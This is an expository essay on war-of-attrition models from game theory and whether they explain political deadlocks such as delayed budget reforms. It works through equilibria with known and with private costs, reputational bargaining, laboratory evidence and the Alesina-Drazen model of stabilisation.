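# Wars of attrition in legislative bargaining, and whether they explain long political deadlocks

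## What a war of attrition is and what it predicts

A war of attrition is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Two sides want a prize that only one can have, and each waits for the other to give in. Waiting harms both sides for as long as the contest lasts, and the first to give in loses the prize to the other. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the model in 1974 to describe contests between animals. Economists, political scientists and legal scholars have since used it to explain late budgets, delayed budget reforms, filibusters in the US Senate (blocking a bill by refusing to let debate end) and the long dispute over whether Puerto Rico should become a state, become independent or remain a commonwealth.

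The stake, v, is how much better winning is than losing for a given side. The waiting cost, c, is what that side loses per unit of time while the contest goes on. A concession is one side giving in, which ends the contest and gives the other side its preferred outcome. The concession rate, which statisticians call a hazard rate, is the chance that a side gives in during the next moment, given that it has not done so yet. "Deadlock" is a wider term than "war of attrition" and covers any period in which the parties adopt no change to the existing policy, the status quo. Some deadlocks do little harm to anyone, and the game does not explain those.

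### Why costly delay needs explaining

Suppose a union and an employer settle on a 4% rise after a six-week strike. Both would have been better off signing the same agreement on the first day, because the workers would have kept six weeks of wages and the firm six weeks of sales. The economist John Kennan, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why are there strikes?* (2007), saw this as the main obstacle to any theory of strikes. If a theory could predict when a strike would start and how it would end, the parties could use it to agree to that ending beforehand and avoid the strike. *Determinants of US Labor Disputes* (Cramton and Tracy, 1994) starts from the same problem, that rational, fully informed bargainers should be able to find an efficient agreement without a dispute.

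The political version concerns governments whose debts are on an unsustainable path. Everyone can see that taxes will have to rise or spending fall, and waiting makes the eventual adjustment larger. Alesina and Drazen (1991), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, argue that such governments delay because groups agree on the need for reform but disagree about who should pay for it. Each group gains from a reform, but gains more if another group bears the larger share, so each has a reason to wait for the others to give in. Alesina and Drazen reject two other explanations. The first is that countries irrationally wait until things get really bad. But anyone can foresee the deterioration, so this explanation works only if the countries that delay are more irrational than the rest. The second is outside shocks, but these don't explain why governments don't reform as soon as the shock arrives,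 or why their eventual reforms often coincide with no visible change in circumstances.

This answer assumes that the two possible settlements are fixed in advance and that the contest ends only when one side accepts the other's. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, describes the game as bargaining in which the proposals cannot change and one participant must acquiesce for there to be agreement. If the sides could split the prize, or draw lots for it and abide by the result, they could avoid the losses from the contest. Maynard Smith observed of the original game that rational beings would agree to toss a coin, and the loser would leave at once. Budgets are divisible and legislators trade favours all the time, so anyone who applies the game to a legislature has to explain why the parties could not compromise.

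### From animal contests to politics

Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, distinguished two kinds of ritual fight. In a tournament, such as a pushing match between two stags, the stronger animal wins. In a display there is no physical contact, or none that decides the outcome, and the animal that carries on longer wins. A display gives no indication of who would win a real fight, so Maynard Smith asked how long an animal should persist in one. He looked for a rule of behaviour that would survive natural selection once a whole population followed it.

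Maynard Smith predicted that persistence should vary a great deal, either between animals or in the same animal from one contest to the next. He also predicted that an animal should display at constant intensity however soon it is going to give up, since a fading display would encourage its opponent to hold on a little longer. The best evidence he could cite was a 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish, which agreed rather well with both predictions. Contests varied widely in length, and the eventual winner and loser behaved alike until close to the end. *The N-Player War of Attrition in the Limit of Infinitely Many Players* (Helgesson and Wennberg, 2018) credits Bishop and Cannings with later proving that Maynard Smith's rule is the only one that survives selection in this game.

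Economists adopted the game within about a decade. *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty* (Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti, 2022) lists the main applications: the private supply of public goods (1984), firms leaving a declining industry (1985 and 1986), strikes (1989), delayed budget reform (1991), rival technical standards (1999) and bargaining in general (2000). In the 1991 application, Alesina and Drazen replaced the animals with social and economic groups. The cost of waiting was the damage from inflation and inefficient taxes, plus the resources a group spent on lobbying to keep the burden off itself. A group conceded by accepting a disproportionate share of the new taxes, which could happen through a vote in the legislature, an election, or a grant of decree powers to a government.

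The model is harder to apply to politicians than to animals. Because of natural selection, biologists have reason to expect animals to reach the equilibrium without working it out. They can also measure both the prize and the losses from holding out on a common scale, reproductive success. Maynard Smith thought the lack of such a scale was a major difficulty in applying game theory to people. A researcher studying a budget dispute, for example, needs another way to compare a lost tax cut with a month of bad headlines.

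### Two equal sides

The stake is the difference between what a party gets from winning the dispute and what it gets from losing. If winning is worth 150 and losing is worth 50, the stake is 100. Levin (2004), in a set of lecture notes titled *Wars of Attrition*, adds two parts to get the waiting cost. The first is what a side spends or suffers directly. The second comes from delay itself, because even the losing settlement is worth something and a side would rather have it sooner. Suppose a party bears direct costs of 1.5 a month and discounts the future at 1% a month. Postponing a losing settlement worth 50 costs it another 0.5 a month, so its waiting cost, c, is 2 a month.

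If two such parties each have v = 100 and c = 2 a month, and each knows the other's figures, they cannot both plan to quit on the same fixed date. If both planned to quit after ten months, each would have an even chance of the prize and would lose 20 by waiting, for an expected gain of 30. Either could hold on one day longer, win for certain and gain about 80. A later date does not solve the problem. If both planned to quit after thirty months, each would expect to win 50 and lose 60 by waiting, so it would do better to quit on the first day.

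What can last is a mixed strategy, that is, a strategy that chooses among dates of concession with set probabilities. A side will leave its date to chance only if every date is equally good for it, and this condition is enough to solve the game. Consider a party deciding whether to wait through one more short interval of length dt. Waiting costs it c · dt. If the rival's concession rate is λ, the rival gives in during the interval with probability λ · dt, and the party then gains v. The party is indifferent when the two are equal:

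c · dt = v · λ · dt, so λ = c/v.

The same reasoning applies to the other side, so each concedes at the rate c/v, which is 2% a month in the example. Either concession ends the contest, so it ends at the combined rate of 2c/v, or 4% a month, and its mean length is v/(2c), or 25 months. Each side's losses over that time average 50, and it has an even chance of winning a prize worth 100. Its expected gain from fighting is therefore zero, the same as if it had conceded on the first day.

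Together the two sides spend 100, the full value of the stake. Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, call this a "rather unsatisfactory feature" of the game. Maynard Smith had tried to make it less strange by specifying what v measures. When two animals fight over food, v is only the effort of finding another meal, because the loser can look elsewhere, so they do not burn up all the energy in the food. Likewise, two parties fighting over a tax bill can waste, on average, at most the difference in value between the two versions of the bill, and both may still prefer either version to the status quo.

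The concession rate stays constant over time. After two years each party has incurred costs of 48, but these make it neither more nor less likely to concede in the next month. The Incidental Economist's *War of Attrition* explains that no decision can recover these sunk costs, so they are irrelevant to the choice of whether to wait another month. That choice is the same in month 24 as on the first day because the stake, the cost of waiting and the rival's concession rate have not changed.

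A constant rate produces widely varying durations. With a mean of 25 months, half of all contests end within about 17 months and 11% within three, while 14% last more than 50 months. Of two disputes with identical stakes and costs, one could easily last two months and the other four years. A single long deadlock is therefore weak evidence for or against the game.

The concession rate stays constant only while the stake and the cost of waiting do. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, solved a general version in which both can change over time. At any date, a side's concession rate equals how fast the other side's payoff from giving in is falling, divided by what the other side would gain by winning at that date. If waiting costs in the example rose from 2 to 6 a month in the tenth month, both sides' rates would jump from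 2% to 6%. Budget disputes often have dates when waiting costs jump, such as the first missed payday, and the game predicts more frequent concessions after them.

### Unequal sides, and an odd result

Now suppose the costs differ. Both stakes are still 100, but each month of waiting costs 1 for Side 1 and 4 for Side 2. Side 2 is now more likely to win, although most people would bet on Side 1. The indifference condition requires each side's concession rate to balance the other side's cost. Side 2 will wait only if Side 1 concedes at 4% a month, while Side 1 needs Side 2 to concede at only 1%. Side 1 therefore concedes four times as fast, and Side 2 wins 80% of the time.

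Side 1's concession rate of 4% a month depends only on Side 2's position. Side 1 itself loses 1 each month it waits and has a 1% chance of winning 100, so it breaks even and any concession rate suits it equally well. If Side 1 conceded at only 2% a month, Side 2 would lose 4 a month in return for a chance worth 2 and would quit immediately. If Side 1 conceded at 6%, Side 2 would gain on average from every month it waited and would never quit, and then Side 1 would have no reason to stay. The rates of 4% for Side 1 and 1% for Side 2 are the only pair at which both sides are willing to keep leaving the outcome to chance.

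Side 2 wins more often but is no better off. The contest lasts 20 months on average, and Side 2 collects an average of 80 and spends 80, while Side 1 collects 20 and spends 20. The equilibrium depends only on the ratio of each side's stake to its waiting cost. If both double for one side, nothing changes, but if only its stake doubles, its rival can concede half as fast. In Levin's example, the two sides have equal costs and stakes of 5 and 10, and the side with the larger stake wins only one contest in three.

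| Stake (both sides) | Monthly cost, Side 1 and Side 2 | Monthly concession rate, Side 1 and Side 2 | Mean length in months | Side 2 wins | Spent by both sides together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 and 2 | 2% and 2% | 25 | 50% | 100 |
| 200 | 2 and 2 | 1% and 1% | 50 | 50% | 200 |
| 100 | 4 and 4 | 4% and 4% | 12.5 | 50% | 100 |
| 100 | 1 and 4 | 4% and 1% | 20 | 80% | 100 |

The last column is relevant to proposals to end deadlocks by making them more painful. If this equilibrium describes legislators' behaviour, docking their pay for every day a budget is late would shorten the contest but not reduce the total waste, because the sides would lose the same amount in less time.

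Few theorists are comfortable with the result for unequal sides. Levin calls it "a bit odd" and suggests that it may be more realistic for the weaker player to drop out immediately. Myatt calls the equilibrium "quirky" and cites Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson, who found it troubling and thought that the weaker player should concede at once. Their doubts are reasonable, because the prediction depends on one side conceding at exactly the rate that keeps its opponent indifferent, even though that side has no motive of its own to choose that rate. This makes the result a fragile basis for predicting who will win a budget fight.

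### Contests that end before they begin

The game has other equilibria, and the simplest has no delay. Suppose Side 1 plans never to give in and Side 2 knows it. Waiting would cost Side 2 money and win it nothing, so it concedes on the first day. Side 1's plan is also a best reply, since it wins the whole prize without having to wait. Either side can be the one that yields, whatever its costs.

In an intermediate case, Side 2 might give in on the first day with a probability of one half and, if it does not, the two sides play the usual waiting game. With equal sides and the earlier numbers, this would cut the mean length from 25 months to 12.5 and give Side 1 an expected gain of 50. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson show that any such opening probability is possible in the basic game, but only for one side. If both sides had some chance of conceding in the first instant, each would rather wait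 that instant to see whether the other conceded.

The parties need some way of knowing which of them is expected to yield, and it need not depend on strength. Maynard Smith showed that animals could settle a contest by any difference both can recognise, such as which of them arrived first, even if it would have no effect on a longer fight. In an experiment by the zoologist Hans Kummer, a male baboon that had watched another male form a bond with a female left the pair alone. When Kummer repeated the test with a new female and swapped the two males' roles, the male that now arrived first kept her. Precedent and incumbency could plausibly settle disputes in a legislature in the same way, for instance where a chamber customarily gives way to the executive on certain appointments.

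A known deadline can also remove the delay. Levin considers a contest in which everyone knows that one side must drop out at a certain date, perhaps because it will have run out of money. That side would do better to leave at the start than to wait for months and then lose, so the contest never gets going. Levin's argument applies only if the deadline forces one particular side to yield, which the end of a legislative session or fiscal year seldom does.

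This weakens the game as an explanation of deadlock. When both sides know the stakes and costs, an immediate settlement and a two-year fight are both consistent with rational play, so an observer can fit the game to either outcome afterwards. Myatt goes further, arguing that the game cannot by itself explain delay once the sides look even slightly different at the outset. Theorists can single out one equilibrium by adding assumptions, such as a time limit or a small chance that a side will fight forever, but the predictions depend heavily on which assumption they add.

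### When each side knows only its own costs

In most political disputes, neither side can see how much holding out hurts the other. A party leader knows how many of their own members are close to breaking ranks but can only guess at the number on the other side. Game theorists call such knowledge private information, and including it makes the model more believable and easier to test.

Suppose the stake is 100 for both sides, and each side's monthly cost lies somewhere between 1 and 4. Each side knows its own cost, but knows only the range of the other's cost and how likely each value is. Now suppose two parties face the same rival, one with a cost of 4 and the other with a cost of 1. Both face the same chance that the rival gives in next month and would win the same prize, so they differ only in their cost of waiting. Whenever another month of waiting isn't worthwhile for the low-cost party,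 it is even less worthwhile for the high-cost party, so the high-cost party always quits earlier. If the two sides looked alike at the start and follow the same plan, the side with the higher cost therefore gives in first, and the odd result of the previous game disappears.

According to Alesina and Drazen, a side concedes on the date when the cost of waiting one more instant equals the probability that the rival drops out in that instant, multiplied by the gain if it does. This is the same indifference condition as before, but it now holds for each side on only one date. Before that date the side strictly prefers to wait, and after it the side would strictly prefer to have conceded. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026) prove in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* that nobody randomises in any equilibrium of this game. This removes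 an awkward feature of the earlier version, in which party leaders had to act as if they chose their concession dates at random. Here each leader has a definite plan, and the outcome looks random to outsiders because they do not know the costs.

How long a side has waited now reveals something about its cost. A rival that is still there after ten months does not have a cost near the top of the range, since a high-cost rival would have left by then. The remaining opponents are therefore tougher on average than those at the start. In the example, the sides about to quit in the first days have a cost of about 4, and they are just willing to wait if the rival concedes at about 4% a month. Much later, the sides about to quit have costs near 1, and the matching rate is close to 1%. The concession rate falls over time, although the stake and every side's cost have stayed the same. Castillo-Quintana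 and Miranda-Romero show that in general, the rival's concession rate at each date equals the waiting cost of the side about to quit, divided by that side's stake. This ratio falls as the weaker sides leave.

Private information also gives a better answer to Kennan's difficulty. The parties do not sign the final settlement on the first day because they do not yet know what it will be. That depends on which side delay hurts less, and neither can learn this by asking. Maynard Smith noted that if contestants could win by announcing how long they meant to last, the only rational announcement would be that they would go on forever. A weak side can announce this as easily as a strong one, but months of delay hurt it more, so holding out is evidence of strength that a weak side cannot easily fake.

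On average, the sides now also expect to gain from fighting, a result Nalebuff and Riley credit to Bishop and Cannings. A side with a cost of 4 expects to gain nothing because it leaves at once. A side with a cost of 1 could copy the plan of a side with a cost of 2 and win just as often at half the cost, so it must expect to gain more.

Nalebuff and Riley found that this version also has a range of lopsided equilibria, in which one side is aggressive and the other passive only because both expect it. The side that delay hurts less can still lose in these equilibria. A related version of the game divides sides into strong types, which never give in, and weak types, which give in if the contest lasts long enough. In both versions, a side learns about its rival by watching it refuse to yield.

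### Predictions to test against real disputes

The two versions make the same predictions about stakes and costs that are common to both sides, but different predictions about the passage of time and who loses. The table's predictions are for contests that do not end on the first day and, when costs are private, for sides that looked alike at the start and use the same plan.

| Change or difference | Each side knows the other's cost | Each side knows only its own cost |
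|---|---|---|
| The stake doubles for both sides | Concession rates halve and the mean length doubles | The same |
| The waiting cost doubles for both sides | Concession rates double and the mean length halves | The same |
| Time passes and nothing else changes | The concession rate stays constant | The concession rate falls |
| One side has the higher waiting cost | That side wins more often | That side gives in first |

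The game applies only where waiting hurts the players, which researchers have to establish first. Alesina and Drazen name two necessary features: staying in the fight must hurt, and the winner must do better than the loser. Many real delays lack the first. Stańczak and Struski (2026), in *A Reverse War of Attrition*, analyse two shops that go on selling old stock at the old price after their suppliers have raised theirs. Each shop earns a profit while it waits, and its shrinking stock limits how long it can do so. A legislator who gains donations and attention from an unresolved dispute may be more like those shopkeepers than like Maynard Smith's animals, in which case increasing the deadlock's harm to the public would not hurry the legislator.

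Researchers also need to measure the stakes and waiting costs before they know the result. A writer who infers that a party's costs were high because it gave in has only restated the outcome. Some costs can be measured independently of the outcome, using unpaid wages, higher interest on government debt or the date of the next election, and these allow a fair test. Disputes over larger sums should last longer, and concessions should come faster once waiting costs rise for both sides.

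The prediction about elapsed time is harder to test than it looks, because the rate at which disputes end can fall in pooled data even if it is constant in each dispute. Suppose half of all budget disputes have a constant 8% chance of ending each month and the other half a constant 2% chance. Disputes in the first group tend to end sooner, so the average for those still unresolved falls from 5% at the start to about 3% after 25 months. A declining rate in pooled data therefore supports the private-information version only if the researcher has allowed for differences between the disputes.

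The terms of the settlement are a further check. In a war of attrition, one side eventually accepts what it had earlier refused, and Alesina and Drazen point out that successful budget reforms often resemble programmes that had failed a few years before. A deal halfway between the original positions fits the game badly, because the game does not allow compromise. Which side gives in is even more informative. If the side that visibly loses less by holding out keeps giving in, that supports the equilibrium that Levin and Myatt found so strange. If the two sides looked evenly matched, but later records show that the one that yielded had been under more pressure all along, that supports the explanation based on private information.

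## Choosing among equilibria, and how people behave in laboratory tests

When both sides know the stakes and costs, the game has equilibria in which one side surrenders immediately and others in which both hold out for a long time. Décamps and colleagues put this first among the difficulties of applying the game to real disputes.

Theorists have tried to narrow the range of equilibria by making the game more realistic and checking which ones remain. The equilibrium with delay often disappears, which is awkward for those who want to use the game to explain deadlock.

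### Whether delay survives small differences

Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2022), in *The Absence of Attrition in a War of Attrition under Complete Information*, made two changes to the version in which each side knows the other's costs. Conditions fluctuate at random during the contest, and one side does slightly better than the other if it gives in. The contestants are two firms in a market too small for both. Each earns a profit that varies with market conditions, and either can leave at any time and receive a fixed sum. The remaining firm then earns a monopolist's larger profits. Both firms know all these amounts, and each decides whether to leave based only on current conditions.

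A political equivalent might be a budget dispute between two parties that depend on the same approval rating. Suppose Party A would concede once approval fell to 40% if it were certain that Party B would never yield. Party B, if equally certain about Party A, would concede at 38%. Above its threshold, each party prefers to stay in the dispute whatever the other does, because it is losing little and conditions may improve.

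In an equilibrium with delay, both parties randomise whether to concede. Party A will do this at a given approval rating only if Party B might also concede there, since nothing else makes waiting worthwhile. The two parties must therefore randomise over the same range of ratings. But each must also start randomising at its own threshold, and the thresholds differ. At 39%, Party A would lose by waiting because Party B was not yet willing to concede, so Party A would give in at once. The same is true if the thresholds are 40% and 39.99%. Georgiadis and colleagues conclude that no equilibrium with delay exists, however small the difference between the sides and however mild the fluctuations.

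This result depends on approval moving randomly. If approval fell steadily along a known path, Party B could concede with a probability of, say, 30% when approval reached 38%, and that prospect could keep Party A waiting through the gap. But in the random process that Georgiadis and colleagues use, once approval reaches 38%, it returns to that level infinitely often within even the shortest interval that follows, so a 30% chance of concession at each return makes concession certain.

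One equilibrium remains in which Party A gives in as soon as approval falls to 40% and Party B never does. If the parties are similar enough, there is also one in which Party B gives in at 38% and Party A never does. Months may pass before approval falls that far, but the parties never both hold out beyond the point at which each would have quit alone. The result therefore rules out the wasteful part of the contest but does not always determine which party gives in. Wasteful delay can still occur if the parties are exactly alike or conditions do not fluctuate, but neither is likely in politics.

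Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2023), in *The War of Attrition under Uncertainty*, accept the mathematics of Georgiadis and colleagues but object to their restriction on how the sides may behave. Georgiadis and colleagues let a side concede for certain under some conditions, or at some rate per unit of time over a range of conditions. They did not let it concede with a chance so small, each time conditions touch one exact level, that repeated touches do not add up to certainty.

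If such behaviour is allowed, delay can return. Party B, which can endure longer, might randomise only when approval touches 38%. Party A might hold out below its own threshold of 40% and concede for certain at, say, 35%. Party A's concession point has to be set so that Party B, at 38%, is indifferent between conceding immediately and waiting for Party A to concede. Each time approval touches 38%, Party B then has to concede with a probability just large enough to keep Party A in the contest until 35%. Between 35% and 38%, both parties endure conditions under which either would have conceded if it had no hope of the other doing so. Décamps and colleagues found that an equilibrium of this form can exist between unequal sides as long as the difference is not too large. In *Mixed Markov-Perfect Equilibria in the Continuous-Time War of Attrition* (2024), they added an example in which the only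 equilibria involve some randomising.

They acknowledge that their work adds equilibria to a game that already had too many, but argue that those in which unequal sides randomise share a structure and so lead to the same testable prediction. As long as neither side quits, the two sides' prospects move in opposite directions, and one side's are best exactly where the other might concede. Share prices would show this pattern for listed firms, but parties have none, so a researcher would need another running measure of how well each party expected to do.

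Given this disagreement, delay between unequal sides depends on whether a party leader might concede with a tiny probability at exactly 38% approval. No one could determine that from legislative records, so the version with known costs is a weak basis for explaining a long political deadlock.

### A small chance that the other side will never yield

Private information about costs does not by itself remove the problem, since Nalebuff and Riley found a continuous range of lopsided equilibria in that version too. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, instead made each side uncertain whether the other is a strong type, which has made a demand and will never accept less. In a legislature, this could be a member who would rather lose office than break a pledge on taxes. Weak types have no such commitment but can gain by imitating strong types.

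A side's reputation is the probability its opponent assigns to its being strong. It rises while the side holds out, because some weak types would have given in by then. The more often weak types concede, the faster it rises, because another month of resistance is then better evidence of strength.

Suppose each side demands 60% of a sum of money, so that conceding leaves it with 40% and the stake is 20% of the sum. Side 1 discounts the future at 1% a month and Side 2 at 2%. Waiting a month for the 40% then costs Side 1 0.4% of the sum and Side 2 0.8%. By the usual indifference condition, Side 1 must concede at 4% a month and Side 2 at 2%. The more patient side concedes faster, which was also the odd feature of the basic game. But here, conceding faster also makes Side 1's reputation grow faster, at 4% a month compared with 2% for Side 2.

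If each side begins with a 5% chance of being strong, Side 1's reputation would reach certainty after about 75 months and Side 2's after about 150. In equilibrium, however, both must reach certainty on the same date. Otherwise, a weak Side 2 would know at month 75 that it faced a strong opponent and would give up immediately. A weak Side 1 would anticipate this and stop conceding shortly beforehand, but then Side 2 would have no reason to wait through the final weeks.

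Side 2 can catch up only by conceding on the first day with some probability. If it might have conceded then and did not, its reputation jumps. Write z₁ and z₂ for the initial chances that each side is strong, and λ₁ and λ₂ for their concession rates. When Side 2 has the slower-growing reputation and needs the head start, its probability of conceding on the first day is

1 − z₂ · z₁^(−λ₂/λ₁).

With the numbers above, this is 78%. If Side 2 does not concede, its reputation rises at once from 5% to 22%, and both sides' reputations then reach 100% in month 75.

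The small chance that a side is strong thus selects a single, more plausible equilibrium. Side 1, which loses less from delay, now wins 85% of the time. In one contest in 400, both sides are strong and neither ever gives in.

This equilibrium involves little delay, though. If the chance of being strong were one in a thousand on each side, Side 2 would concede on the first day 97% of the time. With fixed demands, delay persists if the sides are evenly matched, because neither then needs a head start. But Abreu and Gul show that when the sides can choose from a wide range of demands, delay disappears as strong types become rare. A side that demands less offers its opponent more, so the opponent loses more by waiting and the side's own reputation grows faster. Both sides therefore moderate their demands. In the example, they would settle almost immediately, and Side 1 would get about two thirds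 of the sum.

An upcoming election can bring the delay back. In their survey *Reputational Bargaining*, Fanning and Wolitzky (2020) describe a model by Fanning in which the cost of holding out may rise or fall at some future date, and nobody knows which. Their example is a divided legislature before an election. Each party makes an aggressive demand and waits, hoping the result will leave its opponent unable to hold out. Compromises that both would prefer are available, but a party that offers one gives the other more reason to keep waiting. Delay often occurs in this model even when strong types are very rare.

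Private costs can have a similar effect. In *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption*, Pei and Vairo (2023) studied a buyer who does not know whether a seller's production costs are high or low. If the two possible costs are far enough apart and the low one is likely enough, the buyer makes an offer that only a low-cost seller would accept. A high-cost seller then holds out for a higher price, which delays the trade.

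In another of Fanning's models, the sides must agree before an uncertain deadline, and agreements cluster on the first day and near the deadline, with few in between. Compte and Jehiel found that delay disappears if each side would do better by walking away than by accepting the other's demand. Neither then gains by appearing stubborn, because its opponent would leave instead of giving in. These models are easier to test than the basic game because a researcher can look up or estimate the date of an election, the presence of a deadline and the value of walking away before knowing how a dispute ended.

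### Contests in the laboratory

Experimenters can assign the stakes and costs, so they can check the predictions directly. Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2013), in *War of Attrition: Evidence from a Laboratory Experiment on Market Exit*, recruited 190 people at two American universities for 16 sessions of 20 rounds, and paired them at random in each round. Each person received 100 points a second while both were in the market, and 400 points a second if the other had left. Each also had a private cost for every second in the market, and could leave at any time but not return.

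A person with a cost of 250 lost 150 points a second while sharing and would gain 150 a second alone. The round had a 1% chance of ending each second, so winning was worth an average of 100 seconds of profit, or 15,000 points. Every 3,000 points were worth one dollar, and people typically earned about $15 a session.

Costs ranged from 95 to 405 in half the sessions and from 40 to 460 in the other half. Anyone with a cost below 100 made money even while sharing and had no reason to leave, much like a strong type. The chance of meeting such a rival was about 2% with the narrow range and 14% with the wide one. Because such rivals are possible, the model has only one equilibrium in which everyone follows the same plan. The model predicts earlier exits with the wide range because a rival who is still there is more likely to stay forever. For a person with a cost of 200, the predicted exit time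 is about 87 seconds in the narrow sessions and 63 in the wide ones.

The higher-cost person left first in 76% of pairs and the lower-cost person in 18%. In the rest, the round ended before anyone left. When the two costs were far apart, the higher-cost person left first almost every time. The median gap between actual and predicted exit times was zero, and people left sooner in the wide sessions, as predicted. Oprea and colleagues found no significant difference between describing the cost as money lost by staying and describing it as money forgone by not leaving.

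These figures come from the last ten rounds of each session, after people had practised, and only from rounds long enough for the predicted exit to occur. Low-cost people seldom left first, so the data cover roughly the upper two thirds of costs. The published article reports 3,800 contests, but 190 people playing in pairs for 20 rounds would play 1,900. Even so, the results are good evidence for the private-information version, especially its prediction that the side with the higher cost gives in first.

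Other experiments fit the theory less well. Kirchkamp ran wars of attrition and all-pay auctions, in which every bidder pays their bid whether they win or lose. The two are closely related because both sides in a war of attrition lose the time they spend holding out. Oprea and colleagues report that Kirchkamp's subjects bid less than predicted. There was also weak evidence that subjects bid more when costs were more uncertain, the opposite of the prediction.

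Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman tested a contest among three people who knew one another's costs, in which one had to volunteer for the benefit of all. The person who should have volunteered in theory did so only 41% of the time. A random guess would name the volunteer a third of the time if somebody always volunteered. This is a poor result for the version with known costs, though a three-player game does not directly test the two-player one.

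Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer tested Abreu and Gul's model in an experiment published in 2015. Two bargainers named their demands at the same time and, if these conflicted, each waited for the other to concede. In some sessions, subjects did not know whether their opponent was another person or a computer that never gave way. According to Fanning and Wolitzky, subjects made the computer's demand more often in these sessions than when they knew every opponent was human, which suggests they saw the advantage of appearing stubborn. But many still asked for an equal split, and agreements took longer than the model predicted.

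Heggedal and colleagues later ran a similar experiment that let bargainers walk away. As Compte and Jehiel's theory implies, fewer people imitated the stubborn computer. But the bargaining was no more efficient, because people walked away too often.

Ideas of fairness may explain some of the difference. In a 2019 experiment by Fanning and Kloosterman, one person made all the offers and there was no time limit. An equal split was the only obviously fair outcome, and most pairs reached something close to it almost immediately. In 1979, Roth and Malouf had pairs of people divide the chance of winning a prize. When the prize was worth the same to both, they always split the chance equally. When it was worth three times as much to one of them, agreements clustered around two divisions, equal chances and a 75% chance for the person with the smaller prize. People settled close to the deadline, and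 some never did. Each person could defend a different division as fair, as parties in a tax dispute often can.

### From students to legislators

Subjects in the market-exit experiment left, on average, when the model predicted, even though they did not solve differential equations to decide when to quit. This answers the common objection that the game is unrealistic because nobody makes such calculations. But the subjects had ten rounds of practice and quick feedback, whereas a legislative leader may face only a few comparable disputes in a career, each with different stakes.

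The subjects also paid their own waiting costs. A legislator acts for a party, and much of the harm from a late budget falls on public employees and people who use public services. The legislator's own loss from delay may be much smaller, and no experiment can establish its size in a real dispute.

Conceding could also hurt a party leader much more than the policy loss alone, because the leader concedes in public, to opponents who will remember it in the next dispute, and may lose an election or the leadership as a result. A student who left the market in the experiment lost some points to a stranger and met someone new in the next round.

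A party's decision depends on several people, not one person pressing a button. Its leader may want to settle while its members refuse, or a few members may defect while the leader holds out. Legislators can also compromise, which the market-exit experiment did not allow. In 2020, Fanning and Wolitzky called using reputation models to explain real bargaining data "a wide open area".

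## Delayed budget reforms in countries with large deficits

Alesina and Drazen brought the war of attrition into the study of policy delay with a model of a government whose budget balances until a shock permanently lowers its tax revenue. From then on, the government borrows abroad to cover part of its spending and pays for the rest with taxes that are unusually damaging to the economy. The most important of these is inflation, which works like a tax because printing money to pay the government's bills reduces the value of the money people already hold. As the debt grows, the interest on it and the damaging taxes both rise.

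Two groups, such as labour and business, pay equal shares of these taxes but do not suffer equally from them. In the first version of the paper, from 1989, Alesina and Drazen give the example of poor people, who may have fewer assets that protect them against inflation. A reform, or stabilisation, replaces the damaging taxes with ordinary ones high enough to stop the debt growing. Both groups benefit, but one has to pay more than half of the new taxes. The model fixes the two shares in advance, and a group concedes by accepting the larger one. Each group knows how much inflation hurts it, but not how much it hurts the other.

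### When a group gives in

Let B be the present value of all the taxes the government would have to raise if it reformed today, and α the loser's share of them. The interest rate is r, and γ is the fraction of current spending, including interest, that the government covers with damaging taxes. For every 1 that these taxes raise, a group pays ½ and suffers a further loss of θ, which differs between groups. If λ is the rival's concession rate, a group gives in on the date when

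λ · (2α − 1)B = γr(θ + ½ − α)B.

The left side is the expected gain from waiting a moment longer. The loser pays αB and the winner pays (1 − α)B, so winning rather than losing saves (2α − 1)B.

The right side is the cost of waiting. The damaging taxes raise γrB a year, and a group loses ½ + θ for each unit raised. Waiting also lets the group put off paying the loser's share of the new taxes, but the government borrows in the meantime, and the loser will have to pay α of the interest on the extra debt. After subtracting that interest, the group saves α per unit of damaging taxes, so waiting costs it θ + ½ − α per unit.

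For example, let B be 1,000, the interest rate 5%, the loser's share 70%, and γ one half. The damaging taxes then raise 25 a year. A group with θ = 1 loses 37.5 a year from them and saves 17.5 by not conceding, so its waiting cost is 20 a year. Its stake is 400, so it will hold out as long as it thinks the rival's concession rate is above 5% a year (20/400), and concede when the rate falls to that level.

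The debt, B, appears on both sides of the condition and cancels out. Doubling a country's debt doubles both the amount at stake and the losses from delay, so the model does not predict an earlier reform. This result assumes that harm rises in proportion to taxes.

A group with a low enough θ is a strong type. It never concedes, because it would rather live with inflation indefinitely than pay the larger share. If the loser's share is 70%, any group with θ below 0.2 is a strong type. For their main results, Alesina and Drazen assume that there are no strong types, so reform always comes eventually.

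The debt cannot grow forever, because at some point the loser's taxes would exceed its income. Alesina and Drazen suppose that when the debt reaches this limit, the government threatens to impose something much worse on everyone, and the groups toss a coin to decide who concedes. Groups that would have conceded shortly before then now wait for the coin toss, which gives them an even chance of winning. The model therefore predicts a period in which no group concedes, followed by a settlement when the debt reaches its limit.

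All this describes the equilibrium in which both groups follow the same plan. Alesina and Drazen set aside the other equilibria, including those in which one group concedes immediately, because they wanted to show that such a model can produce delay.

### What lengthens the delay

A more unequal split lengthens the delay. If the loser's share in the example were 60%, the stake would be 200 and waiting would cost 22.5 a year, so the group would give in once the rival's rate fell to about 11%. At 80%, the stake would be 600 and waiting would cost 17.5 a year, so the group would hold out until the rate was below 3%. Both groups reason this way, so concessions come more slowly from the start. With an equal split there is nothing to win, and reform is immediate. Alesina and Drazen treat α as a rough measure of political polarisation, so they predict that polarised countries will have unstable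 budgets for longer.

Reform comes sooner when waiting for it is more painful. If the government covered three quarters of its spending with damaging taxes instead of half, the average delay would fall by a third. A government that prints more money to limit its debt therefore brings the real reform sooner, because it makes life without reform more unpleasant. Indexation, which raises wages and savings automatically with prices, delays reform because it protects people from inflation and so lets them hold out longer. Alesina and Drazen think this may be why governments seem to find it easier to end hyperinflation than high inflation.

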